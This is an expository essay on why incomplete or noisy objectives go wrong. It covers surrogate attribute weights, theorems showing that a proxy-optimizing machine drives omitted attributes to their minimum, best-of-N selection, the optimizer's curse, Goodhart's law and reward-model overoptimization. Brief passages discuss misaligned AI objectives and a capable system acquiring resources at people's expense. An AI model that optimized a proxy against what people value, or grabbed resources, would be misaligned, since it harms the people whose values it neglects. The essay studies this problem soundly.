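In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, Schoemaker and Waid (1982) had 70 subjects evaluate imaginary college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. They estimated each subject's weights in four ways, including asking for explicit trade-offs, having the subject divide 100 points among the attributes, and fitting a formula to the subject's overall ratings. They then used each set of weights, as well as equal weights, to predict that subject's choices between twenty pairs of applicants. The four methods produced systematically different weights but predicted about equally well, while equal weights did clearly worse. The maximum was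 flat among weights that reflected what the subject cared about, but the flat region did not include equal weights.

### What simulations add

Later researchers mostly compared the formulas by simulation. They drew true weights and options at random, gave each formula only the ranking of the weights, and counted how often it picked the best option. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, found that all three formulas worked surprisingly well and that centroid weights were the most accurate. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, had already built centroid weights into a simplified method in which practitioners need only ask their clients for a ranking.

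The ranking of the formulas depends on how the simulation draws the true weights. Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, compared two ways. One treats all sets of weights that sum to 1 as equally likely, as if people divided a fixed number of points. The other draws each weight separately and then rescales them. With twelve attributes and twelve options, the formulas found the best option this often:

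| Formula | Fixed number of points | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order centroid | 83% | 73% |
| Sum reciprocal | 80% | 82% |
| Equal weights | 46% | 59% |

The sum reciprocal formula is a compromise that adds the rank sum and rank reciprocal formulas. Centroid weights do best with a fixed number of points almost by construction, because they are the average of all weights that fit the ranking. Real people's weights seem to be less steep than centroid weights. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained from clients. Sum reciprocal weights were the closest on average, while centroid weights did relatively poorly. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, also found the sum reciprocal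 formula the most robust of those that use only a ranking. Asking how much more one attribute matters than the next improved the results further.

Clients can also get the ranking wrong. Shkurina (2026), in *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?*, simulated experts who sometimes swapped neighbouring attributes in their rankings, more often when the attributes' true weights were close. When swaps were rare, weights based on the experts' rankings led to the best of ten options about 75% of the time. With three attributes and frequent swaps, the figure fell to 64%. A correction that used the direction of the error in each weight raised it to 83%, but that direction is known perfectly only in a simulation. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* reports that judgements about the ratios of weights could still beat the simpler method of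 ranking when both contained random error.

A success rate of 75% may be less bad than it sounds, because the simulations count a narrow miss and a terrible choice as the same failure. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) reports a narrow miss in a study of emergency departments that used language models as the decision makers. Two estimates of one weight led to different choices, but both estimates were close to the value at which the choice switches, and the loss was only 0.20%. Small errors may not change the choice at all. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026) varied five weights by up to 20% each in 2,000 trials, using an invented list of twenty hospital tasks, and the advice on which to automate first stayed fairly stable.

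The simulations by Danielson and Ekenberg and by Shkurina may also make the choice easier than it often is. They draw the scores on different attributes independently, so an option that does well on one attribute is no more likely to do badly on another. If a fixed budget or an engineering trade-off limited the options, more of them would be like the mildest and most powerful bullets. Every formula in these simulations also starts from a complete list of attributes, each with a lowest possible score of 0. A ranking can correct the weight of a listed attribute, but it can't help the friend who forgets to list light.

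## Why does an incomplete objective push what it omits to an extreme?

The friend who forgot about light chose a basement without windows. Russell made the general claim in 2014 that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

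Optimizing an objective that omits light usually reduces light because, as with the basement, giving it up lowers the rent. The omission alone doesn't favor darkness, since the objective gives a dark flat and a bright one the same score when they are otherwise equal.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes two points that Russell made before this claim. The first is that a machine's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to define. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computational resources, because they help it succeed in its task. The second point probably makes the first more serious. As a system acquires more resources, more of the things people value have to compete with its objective.

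### Optima in corners

The clearest case comes from linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. With two attributes, the possible options fill a polygon, and options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. To find the option with the highest sum, we slide this line towards higher sums until it is about to leave the polygon. It last touches the polygon at a corner or along a whole edge, in which case the corners at the ends are as good as any point between them. *LP Formulation and Geometry* proves the same result for any number of attributes.

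In n dimensions, a corner is a point where n independent limits hold exactly. Suppose ten attributes share a single budget and none can fall below zero. At a corner, ten limits must hold exactly, and the budget is only one of them, so at least nine attributes must be zero. With two budgets, at least eight must be zero.

*Positive Mathematical Programming* (Howitt, 1991) describes this as a common problem in computer models of farming. In its example, farmers plant three acres of wheat and two of oats. Wheat earns more per acre, so a linear model with land as its only limit plants all five acres with wheat. Real farmers may mix their crops for reasons the model omits, such as dislike of risk, poorer soil on the additional acres, or limited machinery. Modellers often capped each crop near its observed acreage, but the caps then largely determined the model's forecasts for new policies. Howitt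 instead made each crop's cost per acre rise with its acreage, so the model stops adding wheat once another acre of it would earn no more than an acre of oats.

Diets are another standard example. In *Optimized Diet*, an extract from a textbook on linear programming, a restaurant owner must add vitamins and fibre to each dish as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and old pickled cucumbers. The cheapest solution is 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber, which costs 7 cents and supplies exactly the required amounts of vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre. Nothing in the objective reflects whether anyone would want to eat it. The textbook also includes a story, perhaps true, about George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving such problems. His first optimal diet included several litres of vinegar a day. When he took vinegar off the list, the next solution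 contained about 200 bouillon cubes.

A corner isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose a builder can offer any flat whose scores for rent and light add up to 100. With the tenant's weights of 0.5 for rent and 0.2 for light, the best flat scores 100 on rent and 0 on light. A friend who ignores light would choose the same flat, so leaving it out does no harm.

A curved trade-off, like McClelland's circular frontier, leads to a compromise instead, but only if the proxy gives every attribute some weight.

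### When a neglected attribute survives

Russell wrote "often", and there are exceptions. A neglected attribute may not compete with anything in the proxy. For example, the colour of the front door has no effect on the rent, so a search for the cheapest flat doesn't favour any colour.

Whether two things compete can depend on how people organize the work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, discusses a production worker paid per item. The worker may take too little care of the machine, since maintenance takes effort away from production. If the firm can separate the two tasks so that they no longer compete for the same effort, the problem shrinks or even disappears.

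An attribute that the proxy omits may also rise along with one that it includes. Double glazing cuts heating bills and keeps out noise, so a landlord who cares only about the bills will also provide a quieter flat. The tenant keeps gaining only while better glazing is the cheapest way to cut the bills. Once the glazing is as good as it can be, the next saving may come from making the windows smaller, which leaves the tenant with less light.

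A correlation between the proxy and the real goal in past data is therefore weak protection. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth imagines a university department that maximizes its number of publications as a proxy for research success. Researchers who publish more may well do more significant work too, because ability helps with both. But each researcher has limited time, so producing ever more papers eventually takes time away from significant work, and the department starts flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

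### A theorem that doesn't need straight lines

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of the problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L of them. The model assumes that:

- True utility and proxy utility are continuous, and each rises with every attribute it depends on.
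- Resources are limited. A state of the world s is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The machine moves through states that respect these limits and eventually gets proxy utility as high as it can go. It may take any route.

The crucial assumption is that increasing any attribute always uses up resources. Every attribute then competes with every other, which rules out the front door and the double glazing.

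Theorem 1 states that if the machine settles on a final state, every neglected attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If the final state left light above its minimum, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost without changing proxy utility, which doesn't depend on light. The machine could then slightly increase an attribute that the proxy does include without exceeding the original cost. This would raise proxy utility, so the machine had not yet reached the maximum.

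The proof does not depend on how valuable light is. At the maximum, the machine has given up all the light it can, even where giving up a lot of light raised the proxy only slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may still be good, as it was for the builder's flat.

Their main example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy.

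Suppose the system starts with revenue at 1, quality at 3, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7, for a true utility of 17. As it raises the proxy, it may pass through the state where all four are at 5. True utility is then 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1 if revenue and quality both go up to 7.07, which leaves nothing for diversity and well-being. True utility then drops to 14.1, below where it started. In the simulation by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, true utility also rose at first, and it ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

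This loss is no larger than some that decision analysts have found. The system keeps 71% of the attainable utility, as McClelland's circular frontier would predict, because the angle between the true weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and the proxy's weights (1, 1, 0, 0) is 45°, which has a cosine of 0.71.

Allowing well-being to fall below zero would not make the outcome worse. The constraint adds up squares, so a well-being of −5 uses as much of the budget as +5, and the proxy is highest when well-being is exactly zero. Below zero, the example therefore violates the model's assumption that raising any attribute uses more of the budget. It can show true utility rising and then falling, but not the unlimited losses that the model allows.

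### How far the neglected attribute can fall

Neth gives a simpler example that can. There are two attributes, say happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra point of an attribute doubles its cost, so it is best to balance the two. At the optimum, 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so both attributes are 3.32 and true utility is 6.64. The proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty.

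In Neth's version, beauty can't fall below 0. The proxy is then highest when 2ˣ = 19, so happiness and true utility are both 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, it would take up only about 0.001 of the budget of 20. The machine would give up 10 points of beauty to raise happiness by 0.07, to 4.32, and true utility would fall to about −5.7. Lowering beauty from 0 to −1 adds 0.037 points of happiness, but lowering it from −9 to −10 adds only 0.00007.

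The proxy gives beauty a weight of 0 instead of 1 in both cases, so the error is the same. But the range of beauty grew from 4.25 to 14.3, and the upper bound on the loss, which is the error times the range, grew with it. The actual loss rose from 2.4 points to 12.3.

Even a small weight on beauty would have prevented most of this damage. If the proxy is x + vy, the machine stops lowering beauty where 2ʸ = v × 2ˣ, unless beauty reaches its minimum first.

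| Proxy's weight on beauty | Beauty (minimum 0) | True utility (minimum 0) | Beauty (minimum −10) | True utility (minimum −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4.25 | −2.34 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.25 | −10 | −5.68 |

Halving the weight on beauty loses less than 3% of the attainable utility, so this problem has a flat maximum too. If the minimum were −100 instead of −10, true utility in the bottom row would be about −96, but the results for the positive weights in the table would not change. Even a small weight stops beauty from falling once a further sacrifice would add too little happiness, whereas with no weight beauty falls to the minimum. The difference is still one of degree, since a weight of 0.0001 would let beauty fall to about −9.

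### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which an incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily harmful. Pick any level of true utility u, however low. If a neglected attribute can fall far enough, the machine will end up below u. This holds for every incomplete proxy if, and only if, the following set is compact for every u:

all states s with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

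A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. The set in question contains every state that the available resources allow and whose true utility is at least u, including states where attributes fall below their minimum levels. If this set is compact, then changing the state far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or lowers true utility below u.

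In Neth's example, happiness can never exceed 4.32. A state with a true utility of at least 0 therefore can't have beauty below −4.32, so the set for u = 0 is bounded. Because the set is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy utility. By the argument behind Theorem 1, the machine can raise the proxy further by reducing beauty slightly more, if the minimum allows this. The resulting state has a higher proxy utility than any state in the set, so it is outside the set and its true utility is below 0. If beauty can fall below −4.32, true utility will therefore end up negative.

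Compactness fails when a trade-off stays worthwhile no matter how far it goes. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x the machine gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If x can't fall below 0, the machine ends with y at 5 and a true utility of 10, the best possible. Lowering the minimum for x, the neglected attribute, to −10 improves the outcome, because y rises to 15 and true utility to 20.

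Such endless trade-offs are probably rare, because returns usually diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility it adds for each additional unit of the budget it receives. They prove that, under some technical conditions, compactness holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as its level rises. In the example with happiness and beauty, when happiness is at 4.25 and beauty at 0, the sensitivity of beauty is 19 times that of happiness, but the proxy still directs the whole budget to happiness.

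### Does true utility actually fall?

Neth's first objection to using compactness to explain why proxies fail is that Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the minimum were low enough, and it may not be. In the version where beauty can't fall below 0, if the machine starts with happiness and beauty both at 2, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the person is better off with the machine.

If both attributes start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. It may rise first, because the starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units in the budget. Happiness can rise to 3.58 with no loss of beauty, which brings true utility to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty by more than the last. When happiness reaches 4, beauty is down to 2 and true utility is back at 6. Raising happiness by the last quarter point eliminates the remaining 2 points of beauty. Compactness holds for every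 starting state, so it can't explain why one start leads to a gain and the other to a loss.

The second objection is that compactness rules out any true utility with a lowest possible value. If utility can't go below some level, every affordable state is at or above that level, and the affordable states go on forever in the direction of less beauty. But proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth squeezes the utility in the example into a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula

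1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

This doesn't change the ranking of states. The machine ends up in the same state as before, and compactness still fails.

Squeezing the scale does change the size of the loss. The best state now has a utility of 0.999. The machine's final state has 0.986 if the minimum for beauty is 0, and 0.003 if it is −10. With a minimum of 0, a loss of 2.4 points out of 6.64 has shrunk to about 1%, but with a minimum of −10 the loss is still disastrous. We can tell from a ranking of states that true utility fell, but we need a scale to judge how much this matters.

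Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One is Minimal Balance, the modest requirement that in every state that maximizes true utility, at least one neglected attribute is above its minimum. If it holds, then by Theorem 1 the machine's final state can't maximize true utility. It holds in the happiness and beauty example from either starting point, so we can't use it to determine whether the person will end up worse off than before.

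Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some neglected attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, the machine must then end with lower true utility than it started with. The condition correctly separates the two cases, since it holds for the start at 6 but not for the start at 4, because true utility can't exceed 4.25 when beauty is 0.

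Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the result it is meant to explain. By Theorem 1, every neglected attribute already goes to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present for at least one of them. Whether it would be worse is a factual question about each attribute. It clearly would be for the boiler that might leak carbon monoxide, because no saving on rent makes up for a lethal flat, but it would not be for light in the builder's flat. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat balanced and that there is some reason for the way things are. This argument is more convincing for a proxy that leaves out many important things than for one that leaves out a single minor one.

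Neth also measures the harm in two ways. Ideal proxy loss compares the machine's final state with the best possible state, as did the loss used for the flats. Actual proxy loss compares the final state with the starting state. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 and beauty can't fall below 0, the ideal loss is 2.4 and the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain. The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find out the true utility function and maximize that instead. This is 2.4 points if beauty stops at 0 and 12.3 if it stops at −10.

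All these results concern the state the machine eventually reaches, not how fast it gets there, and Neth accepts that a proxy may do good for some time before it does harm. The person might also replace the proxy in time, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can work under strong assumptions. Some attributes may never reach their minimum, because events outside the machine's control keep pushing them back up.

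## Does having more options by itself make errors worse?

In Neth's example, the machine gave up beauty because this freed resources for happiness. A longer list of options could cause problems even without such a trade-off, because it contains more options that the proxy happens to overrate. Suppose the tenant's friend gives every flat on the market a score equal to its true utility plus a random error. If the friend picks the highest-scoring flat from a million instead of ten, will the tenant get a better flat, or only one whose score is more inflated?

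### Picking the best of N

Suppose the two parts of a flat's score, true utility and error, are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two parts vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the score. Flats that score 4 therefore have an average true utility of 2.

Write e(N) for the expected maximum of N independent draws from this distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of N scores averages √2 × e(N). Half of that is true utility:

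expected true utility of the pick = e(N) / √2 ≈ 0.71 × e(N)

| Flats on the list (N) | True utility of the best flat | Score of the flat chosen | True utility of the flat chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

So more options still help, even though half of the winning score is error on average. The loss in points grows with the length of the list, but it averages 29% of the best flat's utility at any length. As with the university's applicants, the chosen flat's average utility, as a fraction of the best flat's, equals the correlation between the proxy and true utility, which is 0.71 here. If the error's standard deviation were half that of true utility, the correlation would be 0.89 and the loss 11%.

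### The optimizer's curse

The friend will still be disappointed, expecting a utility of 2.18 from a list of ten flats and getting 1.09. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Although each estimate may be right on average, the highest is too high on average, because overrated options are more likely to come first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests everyday examples, such as the checkout lane that turns out slower than it looked.

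A chooser can be disappointed by an option without losing anything by choosing it. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The chosen option therefore falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, but the chooser loses nothing because the other options are no better. With thirty such options, the average disappointment rises to about 2, and the loss is still 0.

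The effect shrinks when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives results for three options with equally spaced true values. These results replace figures from the 2006 paper that were too low because of a simulation error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
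| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the chooser knew beforehand. If everything is normally distributed, this pulls each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is the variance of true utility divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. In the flats example, k is one half, so a score of 4 becomes an estimate of 2.

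If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction leaves their order unchanged and the friend picks the same flat. But it can still affect whether the tenant should move. A tenant whose present flat is worth 1.5 should not leave it for one that scores 2.18 but is really worth about 1.09.

The correction can change the order of the options when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose flats are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The friend gives one flat a 75 after reading the advertisement and another a 70 after a visit. Errors have a standard deviation of 10 for scores based on advertisements and 5 for scores based on visits. The corrected estimates are 62.5 and 66, so the friend should take the second flat, although its original score was lower.

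To apply the correction, the chooser must know how true utility varies across the options and how accurate each estimate is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the calculation is often intractable, and that we can trust it only if the assumed distributions match the world well enough. They doubt that any such assumptions would anticipate the flaws of a proposal that a strong search selected because it looked good under those same assumptions. In simpler settings, the correction can tolerate some wrong assumptions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

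### When a few errors are enormous

The size of a typical error is a poor guide to how good the chosen option will be when there are many options. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, true utility has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. The correlation between the proxy and true utility is only 0.10. But among 1,000 options, about 500 have an error of +10, and the best of these gets the highest score. Its true utility averages 3.04, or 94% of the maximum. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation of 10, the chosen option's true utility would average only 10% of the maximum.

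The difference comes from the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly larger errors become rarer. To reach a score of 10, a flat with a true utility of 1 needs an error of 9, while a flat with a true utility of 0 needs an error of 10. The table shows how many times as likely the better flat is as the worse one to get a given score, for three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential (with frequency proportional to e⁻ˣ) and a power law (with frequency proportional to 1/x⁴).

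| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

If errors are normally distributed, the higher a flat's score, the stronger the evidence that the flat is good. If errors are exponentially distributed, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. If errors follow a power law, which is heavy-tailed, a score of 100 is almost no evidence about the flat's quality, because an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99.

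Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the result of best-of-N selection depends on the tail of the error when true utility has an upper and a lower limit and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the expected true utility of the pick approaches the maximum if the errors are normal. If the errors have exponential tails, it levels off between the average and the maximum. For example, it levels off at 0.74 when true utility is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and exponential errors have the same standard deviation as true utility. With heavy-tailed errors, the pick ends up no better on average than a random one, which is 0.5 in this example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove similar theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for true utility without an upper limit. If a chooser accepts only options above some score and keeps raising that score, expected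 true utility grows without limit when the errors are independent and have light enough tails. It falls back to the average when the tail of the independent error is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility.

These are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They test for these by checking whether the measure and the goal still correlate among the top-scoring options. A correlation near zero indicates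 the weak form and a negative one the strong form.

In one example, the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the error follows a power law but varies only 1/256 as much as the goal. The overall correlation between the goal and the measure used for selection is above 0.9999. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal first rises, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection.

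El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for such errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors do far less harm. By their formula for these errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can still be used to tell top options apart down to about the best one in 50 billion. The goal keeps rising even when selection is stricter than that. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

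The tail of the goal matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among the top options approaches 1. An extreme score then most likely comes from an extremely good option.

### Why short lists hide the problem

A heavy tail may go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose one flat in 10,000 has a dangerous, unserviced boiler and a rent so low that the flat outscores every safe one. From a list of N flats, the friend picks a dangerous one with probability 1 − 0.9999ᴺ, which is 0.1% for 10 flats, 10% for 1,000, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for 100,000. The proxy is just as faulty on short lists, but the friend will probably never discover the fault there.

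Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If two proxies differ only in how good their top-scoring options are, and those options make up a share δ of all options, then best-of-N results can differ by at most Nδ times the range of true utility. When N is 10, the top 0.1% can change the result by at most 1% of the range, so testing on a short list can't rule out a decline on a longer one.

Their simulations illustrate this with lists of up to 512 options and errors drawn from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as a parameter ν increases. For ν between 2.5 and 6, true utility rose and then fell as the list grew, whatever the correlation between proxy and true utility. At ν = 30 it was still rising at 512 options, although the same theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller, but did not prevent it.

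It is hard to tell which kind of error real proxies have. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a language model with one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. This suggests light-tailed errors, but samples of that size contain little information about errors rarer than one in 30,000. Gui and colleagues had correctness data for 65 combinations of reward model and task. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of them, all in programming.

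Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can know in advance how heavy the error's tail is, because measuring the error would require writing down the true goal, which nobody can do. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default under continued optimization. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

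### When bad options have the largest errors

If errors are independent of true utility, choosing the option with the highest estimated utility does no worse in the long run than choosing at random. The flat with the dangerous boiler is worse than a random pick because the landlord's neglect both lowers its true utility and causes the large error in its estimate.

Even normally distributed errors can do harm if their variance depends on true utility. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors vary most at a particular level of true utility, the true utility of the chosen option approaches that level as the number of options grows. In simulations where the worst options had the most variable errors, the chosen option's true utility eventually fell in four of six settings, and in one it ended below that of a random pick. A proxy can fail in this way even if it ranks the options quite well overall.

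Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the group that varies more eventually has the highest score, however far behind it starts. The two groups draw level at about

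n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. When n is far larger than n*, the highest-scoring answer is almost certainly wrong.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also remove any limit on the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail at worse levels. Stricter selection then drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. In a case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal can't fall below 0 and large errors go with low values of the goal, so selection drives the goal to 0. Oddly, the goal falls to 0 faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome once errors depend on the goal.

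El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure correlates with the user's satisfaction at 0.8. The best version gives a satisfaction of 56,539, but the version that scores highest on their measure gives 986. Getting one parameter wrong loses 98% of the attainable satisfaction. However, the example is artificial. Its formula gives up to 100,000 points for an exact match in one round, so the totals depend heavily on near-exact matches, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it as compelling evidence about real systems.

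### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Random error is only one reason a measure fails as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and the number of options matters differently for each.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for error. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a basketball team that picks players by height. The effect occurs with as few as two options, and the overrating grows as options are added. In the table for normal errors at the start of this section, it rises from 0.60 with three flats to 3.44 with a million.

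In extremal Goodhart, the measure works over the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A longer list matters here only if it extends the range. More draws from the same population extend it slowly, and going from 1,000 flats to a million raises the top score from 4.6 to 6.9. But one new kind of flat, like the basement, can extend the range at once.

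Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure instead of selecting by it. Freshly painted flats may tend to have careful landlords, so a tenant who chooses one will probably get a sound boiler too, but painting a flat does nothing for its boiler. A tenant could make the mistake of expecting it to with a single flat, so the error doesn't depend on the number of options. It may be hard to recognize in data, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that in its experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart.

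Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed" history, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras in order to kill them. Similarly, a landlord who learns the friend's formula can improve whatever it counts and neglect the rest. One such landlord is enough, but a long list is more likely to include one. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search through a rich enough space, such as the space of all computer programs, may find options that are themselves agents with other goals. They think that as optimization gets stronger, the four mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

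### A test with an infinite option set

An investor can divide money among assets in infinitely many ways, so if large option sets made every error worse, portfolio choice should show it. The standard method, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s, looks for the portfolio with the highest value of

expected return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. With 25 assets, the method needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, usually estimated from past prices.

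Consider first an error in the utility function. If the investor can also hold cash, the best portfolio is a fixed mix of risky assets, and γ determines only how much money goes into it. An adviser who uses a wrong value g instead of γ gets the mix right and the amount wrong. The share of the attainable gain over cash that the investor keeps is

1 − (1 − γ/g)²

If γ is 3 and the adviser uses 4, the investor keeps 94%. The loss is small because utility is nearly flat around a smooth maximum, and having infinitely many portfolios to choose from doesn't change that. Kallberg and Ziemba (1984) compared several kinds of misspecification and also found that moderate errors in the utility function had little effect, whereas errors in expected returns did about ten times as much harm as errors in variances and covariances.

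Errors in expected returns matter so much because every asset has its own. In 1989 the financial researcher Richard Michaud called optimizers error maximizers, since they put the most money into assets whose returns they overestimate or whose risks they underestimate. Suppose the variances and covariances are known, and the investor estimates the returns of N assets from T months of data. The expected share of the attainable gain that the investor keeps is then

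1 − N / (T × S²)

where S is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio, which is the expected monthly return above that of cash divided by its standard deviation. Each estimated return contributes 1/T to the loss, on a scale where the attainable gain is S².

For a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the monthly S² is about 0.021. With 25 assets and ten years of data, the formula gives −9, so the investor loses nine times as much as perfect knowledge would have gained. The investor would need 1,200 months of data just to do as well as holding cash.

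Adding assets can therefore leave the investor worse off. An additional asset never lowers the value of the best possible portfolio, but it lowers the expected result of the estimated portfolio unless it raises S² by more than 1/T. The investor is exposed to N errors at once and bets most where the error is largest, whereas the friend who picks one flat is exposed to only one error.

Such an investor can apply a correction like Smith and Winkler's by scaling every risky holding down to one eleventh of its size and keeping the rest in cash. This raises the expected result from −9 times the attainable gain to +0.09 times. But the right scaling depends on S², which the investor also has to estimate.

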